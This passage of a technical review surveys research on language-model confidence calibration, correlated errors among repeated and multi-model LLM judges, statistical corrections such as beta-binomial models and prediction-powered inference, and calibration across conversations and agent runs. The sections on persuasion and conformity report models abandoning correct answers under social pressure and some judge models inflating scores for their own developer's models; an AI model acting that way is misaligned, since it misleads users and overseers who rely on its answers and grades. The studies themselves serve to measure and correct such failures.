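These figures depend on access to token probabilities, which many services don't provide. Without them, DINCO reached an ECE of 0.161 for GPT-4.1, about half the 0.338 from the list of guesses, but its AUROC was 0.605, slightly below the list's 0.632. It lowered GPT-4.1's confidence without making the model's errors easier to find. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, DINCO without token probabilities did improve AUROC, from the list's 0.566 to 0.697.

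### Interventions on internal activations

PCHI acts on activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Li, Zhang and colleagues had two small models solve mathematics problems and end each response with "yes" or "no" to say whether they were confident. Qwen3 4B chose "yes" 97.5% of the time. The method works in three steps:

1. After the model has written its answer, a probe (a simple classifier trained on earlier responses) reads the activations and estimates the probability that a confident answer is wrong.
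2. If this probability is below 50%, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, the method rescales the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The change is larger when the probe gives a higher probability.

The answer itself stays the same because the model has already written it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues count the effects on right and wrong answers separately, which tests the method more directly than AUROC. On Qwen, the intervention changed "yes" to "no" for 82.2% of the confident wrong answers and 10.8% of the confident right ones. If a model were confident in 1,000 answers and 800 of them were right, the intervention would, at these rates, change "yes" to "no" for 164 wrong answers and 86 right ones. Of the answers still marked "yes", 95% would be right.

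A gentler version, which intervened at several tokens before the final "yes" or "no", corrected 63.3% of the confident errors and affected only 5.1% of the confident right answers. ECE was also lower, at 0.092. On Gemma, the final-token version corrected 52.5% of the errors, and the gentler version corrected only 9.5%. Steering, a common technique that adds one fixed shift to the activations, corrected less than 1% of the errors on either model.

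PCHI depends heavily on the probe, which determines when to intervene. A user with access to the activations could also use the probe's estimate as a confidence report, without intervening on the model. Both options require training a probe for each model. The experiments covered only mathematics problems with a yes-or-no report, so it is unclear how well PCHI would work for percentages or open-ended text.

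Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, use a blunter method, switching off the same attention heads, typically six to eight, for every question. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE was 0.049 with this method and 0.057 with temperature scaling, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. They don't measure AUROC, so it is unclear whether the method made wrong answers easier to identify.

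The choice of heads mattered. Switching off all the heads that contributed to confident errors cut accuracy to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of those heads evidently also help the model answer correctly.

In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) examine ambiguous questions as a possible source of misplaced confidence. They found directions in the model's activations that separate ambiguous sentences from clearer rewrites. Steering along these directions improved calibration only sporadically. Retraining the model while penalising changes in any other direction improved it more consistently, mainly by reducing overconfidence, and had little effect on accuracy.

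### Results for models from 2026

Stronger models still overstate their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a question-answering test in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated 123 answers at 90 or more. Its average confidence in those answers was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. The standard error for that many answers is about 3.4 points, so chance can't explain the gap of about 16 points. Confidence of 98.5% means odds of 66 to 1, but these results support only about 5 to 1.

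In a harder condition where the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol still rated 118 answers at 90 or more and only five between 60 and 89. Ratings this similar don't help much in choosing which answers to check. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra first listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, then spent about three weeks on them. The researchers excluded problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The average forecast was 62%, and the model solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored 0.093.

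The forecasts were still informative. The model solved 3 of the 61 problems it had rated below 70% and 6 of the 26 it had rated higher, and AUROC was 0.714. But these results rest on few independent successes, because the model solved two linked problems with one argument and three with another.

Selection also explains part of the overconfidence. If forecasts contain random errors, keeping only those of at least 50% favours the ones that are too high. A forecast made before an attempt differs from confidence in a finished answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, proposes scoring such forecasts against the model's accuracy over repeated attempts at the same question, but Khaitan and colleagues had only one outcome for each problem.

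OpenAI has since released newer models, which may be better or worse calibrated. Readers can look for comparable figures on the leaderboard that Scale AI, a data company, runs for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Scale AI ranks the models by accuracy but also calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence.

### What question-answering tests can and can't measure

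Question-answering tests can measure how overconfident a model is on a given set of questions, but the result depends heavily on the set. Before ConfTuner training, the Llama model tested had an ECE of 0.147 on StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated steps of reasoning, and 0.480 on HotpotQA. Sets like SimpleQA, which are designed to be hard for leading models, are likely to make overconfidence look worse than it is on everyday questions.

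The result also depends on how strict the grading is. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. Stricter grading doesn't change a model's stated confidence, so it makes an overconfident model look more overconfident.

Most of these tests use short answers that a program or another model can mark. To test longer texts, Wang and Stengel-Eskin split biographies written by Qwen3 8B into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. DINCO lowered ECE from 0.433 to 0.076 and raised AUROC from 0.625 to 0.767. But checking claims this way works only if Wikipedia covers them, and much of what people ask language models to write, such as advice and plans, has no such reference.

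Scoring answers one at a time also leaves out how errors coincide, which determines how much the agreement of several outputs is worth.

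## Measurements of how far repeated answers and panels of models err together

Researchers test how far agreement between answers can be trusted by putting the same questions to one model many times, or to many models, and checking whether the mistakes fall on the same questions. Most of these studies use language models as judges that grade or compare texts written by other models. Developers often ask one judge several times, or ask a panel of different judges, and use the majority answer.

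### Ten ratings from one model

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with reference answers. Human annotators had already labelled every answer. There were 150 answers from a balanced set, about half of them right, and 100 from a harder set, 24 of them right. Each model rated each answer ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in total. One prompt was the benchmark's own, another also asked how difficult the case was, and the third left out the reference answer, so the model had to solve the problem itself.

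If the ten ratings were independent, the share of acceptances would vary from answer to answer only by chance, with variance $p(1-p)/10$, where $p$ is the average acceptance rate. Zhang and Martinez divided the observed variance by this figure to get the design effect, then calculated the intraclass correlation from it. They did this separately for right and wrong answers, because pooling them would make even a perfect judge's ratings look like correlated error. Such a judge accepts every right answer all ten times and never accepts a wrong one.

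On the balanced set, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93 for every combination of model and prompt, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. With the benchmark's own prompt, Qwen3-32B had a correlation of 0.72, so ten of its ratings were worth 1.34 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.39. Larger models did not clearly have lower correlations. With the same prompt, a model with 1 billion parameters had the highest correlation and one with 26 billion had the second highest.

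A model that accepts a wrong answer once usually accepts it again. The models' own difficulty ratings did little to identify such answers. They accounted for at most 35% of the extra variation, partly because the models rated almost everything as easy.

### How correlated ratings hide errors

Many users have no labelled answers, but latent class models can estimate a judge's error rates from its ratings alone. Dawid and Skene used these models in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates. The models treat the true label as unknown and estimate the share of answers that are right, the false acceptance rate (how often the judge accepts a wrong answer) and the false rejection rate. The usual version assumes that a judge's ratings of the same answer are independent given the true label. The number of acceptances then follows a mixture of two binomial distributions, one for right answers and one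 for wrong ones.

Suppose a judge rates 50 right and 50 wrong answers ten times each and always repeats its first verdict. It accepts 45 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so its false rejection rate is 10% and its false acceptance rate is 20%. Across the ten ratings, 55 answers are always accepted and 45 never are. If the ratings were independent, a judge with a 20% false acceptance rate would almost never accept a wrong answer all ten times. Fitting a model that assumes independence therefore gives estimates of zero for both error rates and 55% for the share of right answers.

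The independence model underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, by a median of 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value that Zhang and Martinez computed from the human labels.

### The beta-binomial correction

Their correction lets answers differ in how likely the judge is to accept them. Let $w$ be the share of answers that are right, $a$ the false acceptance rate, $b$ the false rejection rate and $\rho$ the correlation between two ratings of the same answer. The method has three steps:

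1. Give every answer its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a Beta distribution, as Bowyer and colleagues do for clusters. The mean is $a$ if the answer is wrong and $1-b$ if it is right, and the correlation $\rho$ sets how widely the probabilities spread around it.
2. Treat the $N$ ratings of an answer as independent given its own probability. Averaging over the Beta distribution turns each binomial into a beta-binomial, so the number of acceptances $k$ follows

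$$k \sim (1-w)\,\mathrm{BetaBin}\bigl(N,\,as,\,(1-a)s\bigr) + w\,\mathrm{BetaBin}\bigl(N,\,(1-b)s,\,bs\bigr), \qquad s=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

3. Fit $w$, $a$, $b$ and $\rho$ together to the observed counts.

With $a = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0$, every wrong answer has a 20% chance of acceptance each time, and about one wrong answer in ten million is accepted ten times in a row. With $\rho = 0.7$, most wrong answers have a chance close to 0 or close to 1, and about one in twelve is accepted ten times in a row, although the average false acceptance rate is still 20%. The extra parameter therefore lets the model fit many unanimous verdicts without pushing the error rates towards zero.

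Estimating $\rho$ from unlabelled ratings generally takes at least five ratings per answer. With $N$ ratings, the count has $N+1$ possible values, whose probabilities add up to one, so the data provide $N$ equations. There are four unknowns, so three ratings are too few. Four ratings give four equations, but these are nonlinear and can have two solutions. For instance, suppose half the answers are right, the error rates are 15% and 10%, and the correlation is 0.5. The counts from four ratings then have the same distribution as if 25% of the answers were right, with error rates of 38% and 5% and a correlation of 0.71. A fifth rating adds an equation that rules out the false solution for almost every set of true values.

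On the balanced set, the correction raised the coverage of 95% intervals from 0% to 90% for the false acceptance rate, and from 62% to 90% for the share of right answers. But it also made the intervals much wider. The average width for the false acceptance rate rose from 0.04 to 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1. The wider intervals reflect more fairly what the ratings contain, but they are often too wide to act on.

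The correction failed more often on the harder set, where its intervals contained the false acceptance rate only 57% of the time. The correction assumes that a judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, because without that assumption, swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" would fit the counts equally well. Without the reference answer, all seven models violated this assumption on the harder set, and the intervals missed both error rates for all of them. The other misses all came from the smallest model, which accepted right answers only 7 to 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones. This difference, the acceptance gap, largely determines how well the method can tell right answers from wrong ones.

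High correlation also makes the corrected estimate less accurate. Zhang and Martinez simulated judges whose two error rates added up to 0.25 and who rated each answer ten times. The corrected estimate was 0.02 too low at a correlation of 0.5, 0.10 too low at 0.75 and 0.19 too low at 0.9. Coverage at those correlations was 88%, 56% and 36%, though these figures aren't directly comparable with the main study's because the simulations used a simpler fitting method. Correlations above 0.7 matter most, since six of the seven real models had correlations that high with the benchmark's own prompt.

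In the same simulations, a single rating classified 86% of the answers correctly. A majority vote of ten ratings classified 99.6% correctly when the ratings were independent, 88.5% when their correlation was 0.5, and 86.5% when it was 0.9, about the same as a single rating.

### Panels of different models

A panel of different models should do better if their mistakes differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the four tasks, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose which of two hypotheses was right, and in the fourth, which of two responses was better. Each task had 1,000 items. In the first three tasks, 100 people had labelled every item, and the majority label counted as correct.

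The study also estimated how accurate the panel would be if the models erred independently. For the sentence tasks, it measured how often each model confused one label with another at three levels of difficulty. It then simulated votes in which the models had the same error rates but were otherwise independent.

| Task | Effective number of judges | Accuracy if independent | Panel's accuracy | Best single model |
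|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.2 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.4 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (two hypotheses) | 2.5 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (two responses) | 2.0 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel's accuracy was 7 to 22 percentage points below what independent voting would achieve. The panel never clearly beat its best member, though identifying that member would have required labels. On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time instead of the expected 0.02%. Rewording the prompt or raising the sampling temperature made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step made matters slightly worse, lowering the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9.

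People disagree on many items in the sentence tasks, and a model that sides with a large human minority is marked wrong. This probably explains some of the shared error, but not all of it. The effective number was still only 2.7 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and the RewardBench items have definite answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared far more models and instead measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

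Models from the same developer agreed on 7 percentage points more of their errors on the Hugging Face data and 2 points more on Helm. A shared base architecture added another 8 points on the Hugging Face data. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13 points more of their errors than two average models. If this pattern holds for newer models, panels of the best available models may be among the least diverse.

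Random choice is a weak baseline for these figures because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make agreement rise with accuracy, since accurate models would agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, which the effective number depends on.

Shared errors also distort evaluation when one model's answers are used as the key for grading others. Weaker models get credit for mistakes they share with the grader, and stronger models lose credit for correct answers that the grader got wrong. Kim and colleagues found both effects on Helm, and some graders gave especially inflated scores to models from their own developer.

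In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some of the agreement between rankings is legitimate, because some applicants suit the job better than others.

### Another run or another model

Two other studies compare judges that vary in how much they have in common. Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation between two judges that differed only in their random training seed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt and compared pairs within a model family with pairs from different families. The table applies the effective-number formula to ten outputs at each measured correlation. Only comparisons within a row are fair, because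 the tasks differ between studies.

| Study | What the similar outputs share | Correlation, similar outputs | Correlation, different models | Ten similar outputs are worth | Ten different models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | Same model and prompt | 0.50–0.93 | not measured | 1.1–1.8 | – |
| Hossain and colleagues | Same model and training, new seed | 0.36–0.39 | 0.24 | 2.2–2.4 | 3.2 |
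| *SynthAVE* | Same model family | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Same developer | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

In every comparison, an answer from a different model added more independent evidence than another answer from the same model, but sometimes only slightly more. In the nine-judge study, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.9.

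Accuracy matters as well as correlation. Suppose a first estimate of some quantity has an error with variance 1, and the second has a typical error $r$ times as large and a correlation of $\rho$ with the first. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1+r^2+2\rho r}{4}$$

Averaging an estimate with one from a second run of the same model, which has the same typical error ($r = 1$), lowers the error variance by 15% if the correlation between their errors is $\rho = 0.7$. Using an equally accurate different model with $\rho = 0.39$ instead lowers it by about 30%. If the different model's typical error is more than about 1.2 times the first model's, it helps less than a second run would. Beyond about 1.4 times, the average is worse than the first estimate alone.

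Panels therefore do best when their members are about equally good, which may be why results vary so much. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed each individual configuration. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median of several judges' scores on seven sets of graded texts, and the median did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of them.

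That paper also tested Jev, a decision model that isn't a language model. Jev confidently disagreed with the label on 83 items, and the median of three language models gave the same verdict as Jev on 82 of them. So Jev shared nearly all of these apparent errors with the language models, although when such different systems all contradict a label, the label may be wrong.

A different kind of evidence can help a panel more than another opinion. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, studied panels that judge computer code and replaced one judge's vote with the result of a test suite. The effective number of votes did not measurably change, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on decisions with a one-vote margin, the only ones that replacing a single vote can change.

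### Weighting judges by their reliability

Weighting judges by reliability works well against noise, because a noisy judge makes mistakes that the others don't and so stands out by disagreeing with them. Errors that most of the judges share look like agreement, and a weighting method may even give more weight to the judges that make them.

The classical approach assumes independent votes and gives a judge that is right with probability $p$ a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A judge that is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight and is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, applied a version of this to 38 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses in which one response is objectively better. The log score (lower is better) was 0.50 with the three most accurate judges, 0.80 with the best ten, and 1.22 with all 38, whereas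 always reporting 50% scores 0.69. Adding judges should have improved the forecast if their votes had been independent. Because the votes were dependent, combining them as if they were independent made the forecasts from ten and 38 judges so overconfident that they scored worse than always reporting 50%.

Li then recalibrated the combined probability on labelled pairs and found that the full panel beat smaller selections, with a log score of 0.016. These scores look suspiciously good. Even the majority vote, which was wrong on 30% of the pairs, scored 0.023 after recalibration, and a score that low allows at most about 3% of verdicts to be wrong. Adjusting a single probability can't correct that many mistakes. Such scores could arise if nearly all the pairs had the same label, for example because the data always listed the better response first. Recalibration could then learn the label without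 using the judges' verdicts. The result is therefore weak evidence for keeping every judge.

Recalibrating after combining is still a sound idea, but like tempering, it corrects only the average overconfidence that shared errors cause.

Other methods estimate reliability without labels. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength $s_i$ and makes the probability of preferring one text over another depend on the difference. Their version divides that difference by a number specific to judge $k$:

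$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

A judge whose preferences don't fit any consistent ranking gets a large $\sigma_k$ and so has less influence. When eight small models judged news summaries, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.45 for simple averaging, 0.49 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.51 with the judge weights. The learned weights closely tracked how rarely a judge contradicted itself, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But a judge can be consistently wrong, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a liking for longer responses, it may persist in the final ranking.

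*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) treats the quality of each text as an unknown number and estimates how strongly each judge's ratings respond to it. This protects well against noise. When Ahn added up to eight judges that rated summaries at random, the correlation of the simple average with human ratings fell from 0.54 to 0.44, while the weighted result stayed between 0.54 and 0.56. But the method assumes that only quality links the judges' ratings. If most judges reward length, its estimates of quality would partly measure length, and the judges who reward length most would get the largest weights. Ahn leaves models of dependence to future work, but did test CARE, an earlier method designed to separate shared influences from quality. CARE scored slightly lower than Ahn's method on all three data sets.

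*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for removing one shared error, the tendency of language models to favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Each judge compares the two responses twice, once in each order. If the log odds for response A are 3 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, the average of 2 reflects the judge's preference, and position adds 1 in the first case and subtracts 1 in the second. This works even if every judge has the same position bias, because swapping the order reverses the bias but not the preference. A shared liking for long responses doesn't change with the order, so the method would count it as genuine preference.

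Weighting also did little for the nine-judge panel. Weighted voting raised accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even with labels for estimating each judge's accuracy. The Dawid–Skene method, which needs no labels, lowered it to 70.7%. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed a fifth of the gap to the accuracy expected from judges with independent errors on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. This fits the earlier finding that such weights are fragile.

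### Using a labelled random sample instead

If the goal is an overall rate, one can avoid modelling the errors and measure them directly. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, takes the model's average verdict over all cases and corrects it using a random sample that people have labelled. With $N$ unlabelled cases, $n$ labelled ones, verdicts $f$ and true labels $y$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

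Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. People check a random 100 and find that 60 are right, while the judge accepted 72 of the same 100. The estimated share of right answers among all 10,000 is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.72, or 58%. If the judge wrongly accepted 14 answers in the sample and wrongly rejected 2, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, compared with 4.9 from the human checks alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 65 more human checks.

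The estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judges make. A mistake that every judge makes is as common in the sample as in the other cases, so the correction removes its effect on the average. But people have to label a new random sample for each new kind of case, and the labels have to be right. Zhang and Martinez found some published labels hard to settle even in their own benchmark.

The beta-binomial model can also use labelled cases, and Zhang and Martinez compared the two approaches in a simulation. A judge rated 500 answers ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5, and 50 randomly chosen answers had labels. The true share of right answers was 0.30. The table gives the typical error of each estimate for a good judge, a weak judge and a judge that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

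| Method | Acceptance gap 0.75 | Acceptance gap 0.20 | Acceptance gap −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial model with labels | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| PPI | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.108 |
| Labels alone | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| Majority vote, no labels | 0.067 | 0.215 | 0.321 |
| Beta-binomial model, no labels | 0.083 | 0.318 | 0.375 |

The beta-binomial model with labels was the most accurate throughout, but the simulation generated its data from that model. Real errors may not follow a Beta distribution, and PPI's guarantee would still hold in that case while the model's would not. For the two poor judges, the ratings added almost nothing to the 50 labels.

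PPI did worse than the labels alone for both poor judges because it gives the judge's verdicts full weight whether or not they are informative. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the verdicts by a weight estimated from the labelled sample. This weight is close to zero if verdicts and labels are unrelated. With a perfectly chosen weight and many unlabelled cases, the variance of the estimate is $1-r^2$ times that from the labels alone, where $r$ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. If the correlation were 0.8, an estimate using 100 labels and the verdicts would be as precise as one using about 280 labels alone.

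*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPI++ can do worse than using the labels alone when the sample is small, because estimating the weight adds error. The developers of PPI++ had said that it always does better. For normally distributed data, it does better only if $r$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50. Using the same labels to choose the weight and compute the estimate also tends to make the intervals too narrow. Splitting the labels in two avoids this but raises the thresholds to 0.35 and 0.21.

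*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades. Repeating the judge's ratings barely changes this limit, because it hardly raises their correlation with the truth.

The choice also depends on whether one needs an overall rate, which is all PPI gives, or a judgement on each answer. The beta-binomial model gives a probability for every answer, but labelling some answers doesn't make the probabilities for the others more informative. In the real data, labelling 10% of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 0.12 to 0.03 when the acceptance gap was positive. (The labelled answers contained right and wrong ones in nearly the same proportion as the full set, which makes this result look better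 than it should.) The ranking of the unlabelled answers got slightly worse, with AUROC falling from 0.81 to 0.75. In the example of the 10,000 answers, the labelled sample shows that the judge accepts about 12 percentage points too many, but not which of the other answers it should have rejected.

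## Studies of confidence across conversations and agent runs

In a conversation, each reply depends on the earlier ones, so a mistake in the first reply can carry into the rest. The same is true of agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, such as searching the web or running commands, and choose each step based on the results so far. A model therefore gets a fresh chance to answer a question correctly when asked again in a new conversation, not when asked a follow-up question in the same one.

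### When a model builds on its own answers

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether models become more confident just by elaborating on their earlier answers. The study used 150 factual, technical and open-ended questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 answered a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. As a control, each model answered the same question five times in separate conversations. Harshavardhan predicted in advance that confidence would rise in all three models. The table shows how confidence changed between the first and fifth replies, in percentage points.

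| Model | Factual | Technical | Open-ended | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −9.4 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 | +0.7 |

Claude's confidence fell and GPT-5.2's rose slightly, but only Claude's overall change was statistically significant (p = 0.029). To save money, Harshavardhan used only 15 of the 150 questions per model in the conversations, five of each kind, and Claude's result comes almost entirely from the five open-ended ones. With three models tested, the probability that at least one would produce a p-value this low by chance is about 8%. One follow-up question, about what the model was most and least confident in, may also have lowered its confidence.

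The study's calibration figures are harder to interpret. In the control condition, Gemini's ECE was 0.327 the first time it answered the questions and 0.005 the second time. Harshavardhan describes this as a natural improvement that building on earlier answers prevents, but the repeats took place in separate conversations, so the second could not benefit from the first. Grading is a more likely explanation, because the study scored every answer as right or wrong even though the open-ended questions have no single correct answer. A model that is almost certain of all 15 answers has an ECE of about 0.33 if only the five open-ended ones are marked wrong, and close to zero if all 15 are marked right.

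### Persuasion in the second turn

Using questions with agreed answers avoids that problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B such questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answer. They used the length-adjusted token score as the measure of confidence. They measured ECE separately for each turn, because an average over whole conversations can hide a badly calibrated turn.

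| Question set | ECE, first turn | ECE, second turn |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.4% | 26.4% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 7.3% | 21.6% |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 24.1% | 35.0% |

The model became overconfident, and many more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the answer changed from right to wrong. Token scores depend heavily on the preceding text, which might explain part of the effect, but the model's stated confidence also became less calibrated, with its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA rising from 22.0% to 41.7%. Gemma 2 9B was less affected. The ECE of its token scores rose from 10.2% to 15.5% on the same questions.

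To correct this, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a small network to estimate confidence from the language model's activations. They sorted the training replies for each turn into bins by token score and used each bin's accuracy as the target. Every answer in a bin with 60% accuracy, right or wrong, therefore had a target of 0.6. Llama's second-turn ECE fell to between 2% and 7% on the three question sets.

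Since every answer in a bin has the same target, this training mainly teaches the network to recalibrate each turn separately and does little to teach it to distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a bin. The Brier score on TriviaQA improved only from 0.222 to 0.200. The team also used the corrected confidence during generation to help choose whether the model should keep or change its first answer, which improved accuracy under persuasion.

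### When other participants agree on a wrong answer

Social pressure can also break the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) had four open models answer multiple-choice questions alone, and used those answers to set a cut-off for prediction sets that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. When the models saw the same questions after an invented conversation in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer, the sets contained the correct answer only 74% of the time. When the other participants disagreed with each other or were all correct, coverage was about 94%.

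The questions are the same in both conditions, but the model's probabilities change. Suppose the cut-off keeps every option with a probability of at least 10%. A correct option that gets 30% when the model answers alone is in the set, but it drops out if the conversation lowers its probability to 5%. Hu and Su counted these crossings in one run of the experiment. The correct option left the set in 19.8% of cases and entered it in 3.2%, a net loss of coverage of 16.6 percentage points. The coverage guarantee does not hold here because it requires calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, and answers given alone are not exchangeable with answers given under pressure.

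Pressure lowered some models' confidence in the correct answer much more than others'. When answering alone, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B both gave the correct option an average probability of about 0.75. Under pressure, this fell by 0.75 for Qwen and by 0.15 for Gemma. With a separate cut-off for each model, Qwen's coverage was 61% and Gemma's was still 90%. A model's initial confidence was therefore a poor predictor of how much its coverage would fall, and the share of answers it switched under pressure was a better one.

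Averaging the four models' probabilities did not solve the problem, because all four had read the same false messages and their errors were correlated. Coverage of the averaged predictions fell from 90% to 76%. It fell most on questions where the correct option had barely made it into the set, dropping from 87% to 47% among the tenth of questions just above the cut-off.

A standard repair, giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, has no effect here because the questions haven't changed and every weight is 1. Recalibrating on answers given under the same pressure restores 90% coverage, but the average set grows from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts alone only when a single option remains would do so on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before any pressure. Recalibrating also requires knowing in advance which answers will be given under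 pressure.

### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Suppose an agent's task takes 20 steps, the agent reports 95% confidence in each, and 95% of such steps do succeed. If the task needs every step to succeed, multiplying the reports gives a 36% chance of success, which is correct if steps fail independently. If the steps instead all succeed or all fail together, for example because the only possible cause of failure is a misread instruction that ruins every step, the chance is 95%.

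Dependence can also work the other way. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give an example with two steps and a coin toss. The first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, so a report of 50% is calibrated for each. The product is 25%, but the run never succeeds. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

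$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, both succeed 85.5% of the time, compared with 81% if they were independent. For longer runs, pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate the chance that every step succeeds. That chance is always the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Estimating these conditional chances requires runs that have had no errors so far, and there are fewer of these at each later step.

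When an early error makes later errors more likely, multiplying the steps' separate success rates underestimates the chance of an error-free run. Lin and colleagues found this beyond the first few steps in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. So if multiplying an agent's confidence reports for each step gives a figure far above its real success rate, carried-over errors alone can't explain the gap. Overconfidence in the individual steps is a more likely explanation.

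Many agents can also recover from a failed step by trying again, so a run can succeed even when one of its steps fails. If a step instead counts as successful whenever the run can still succeed after it, multiplying the steps' probabilities works again. But this requires judging whether the run can still succeed, which is the original problem.

### Confidence halfway through a run

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked agents to report their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, searched the web to answer 646 difficult questions, with eight runs per question and up to 80 tool calls per run. Mean confidence was 77% halfway through a run and 65% at the end, but only 31% of runs succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 halfway through and 0.34 at the end. Both values equal the gap between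 mean confidence and the success rate, so the reports were too high in every confidence bin.

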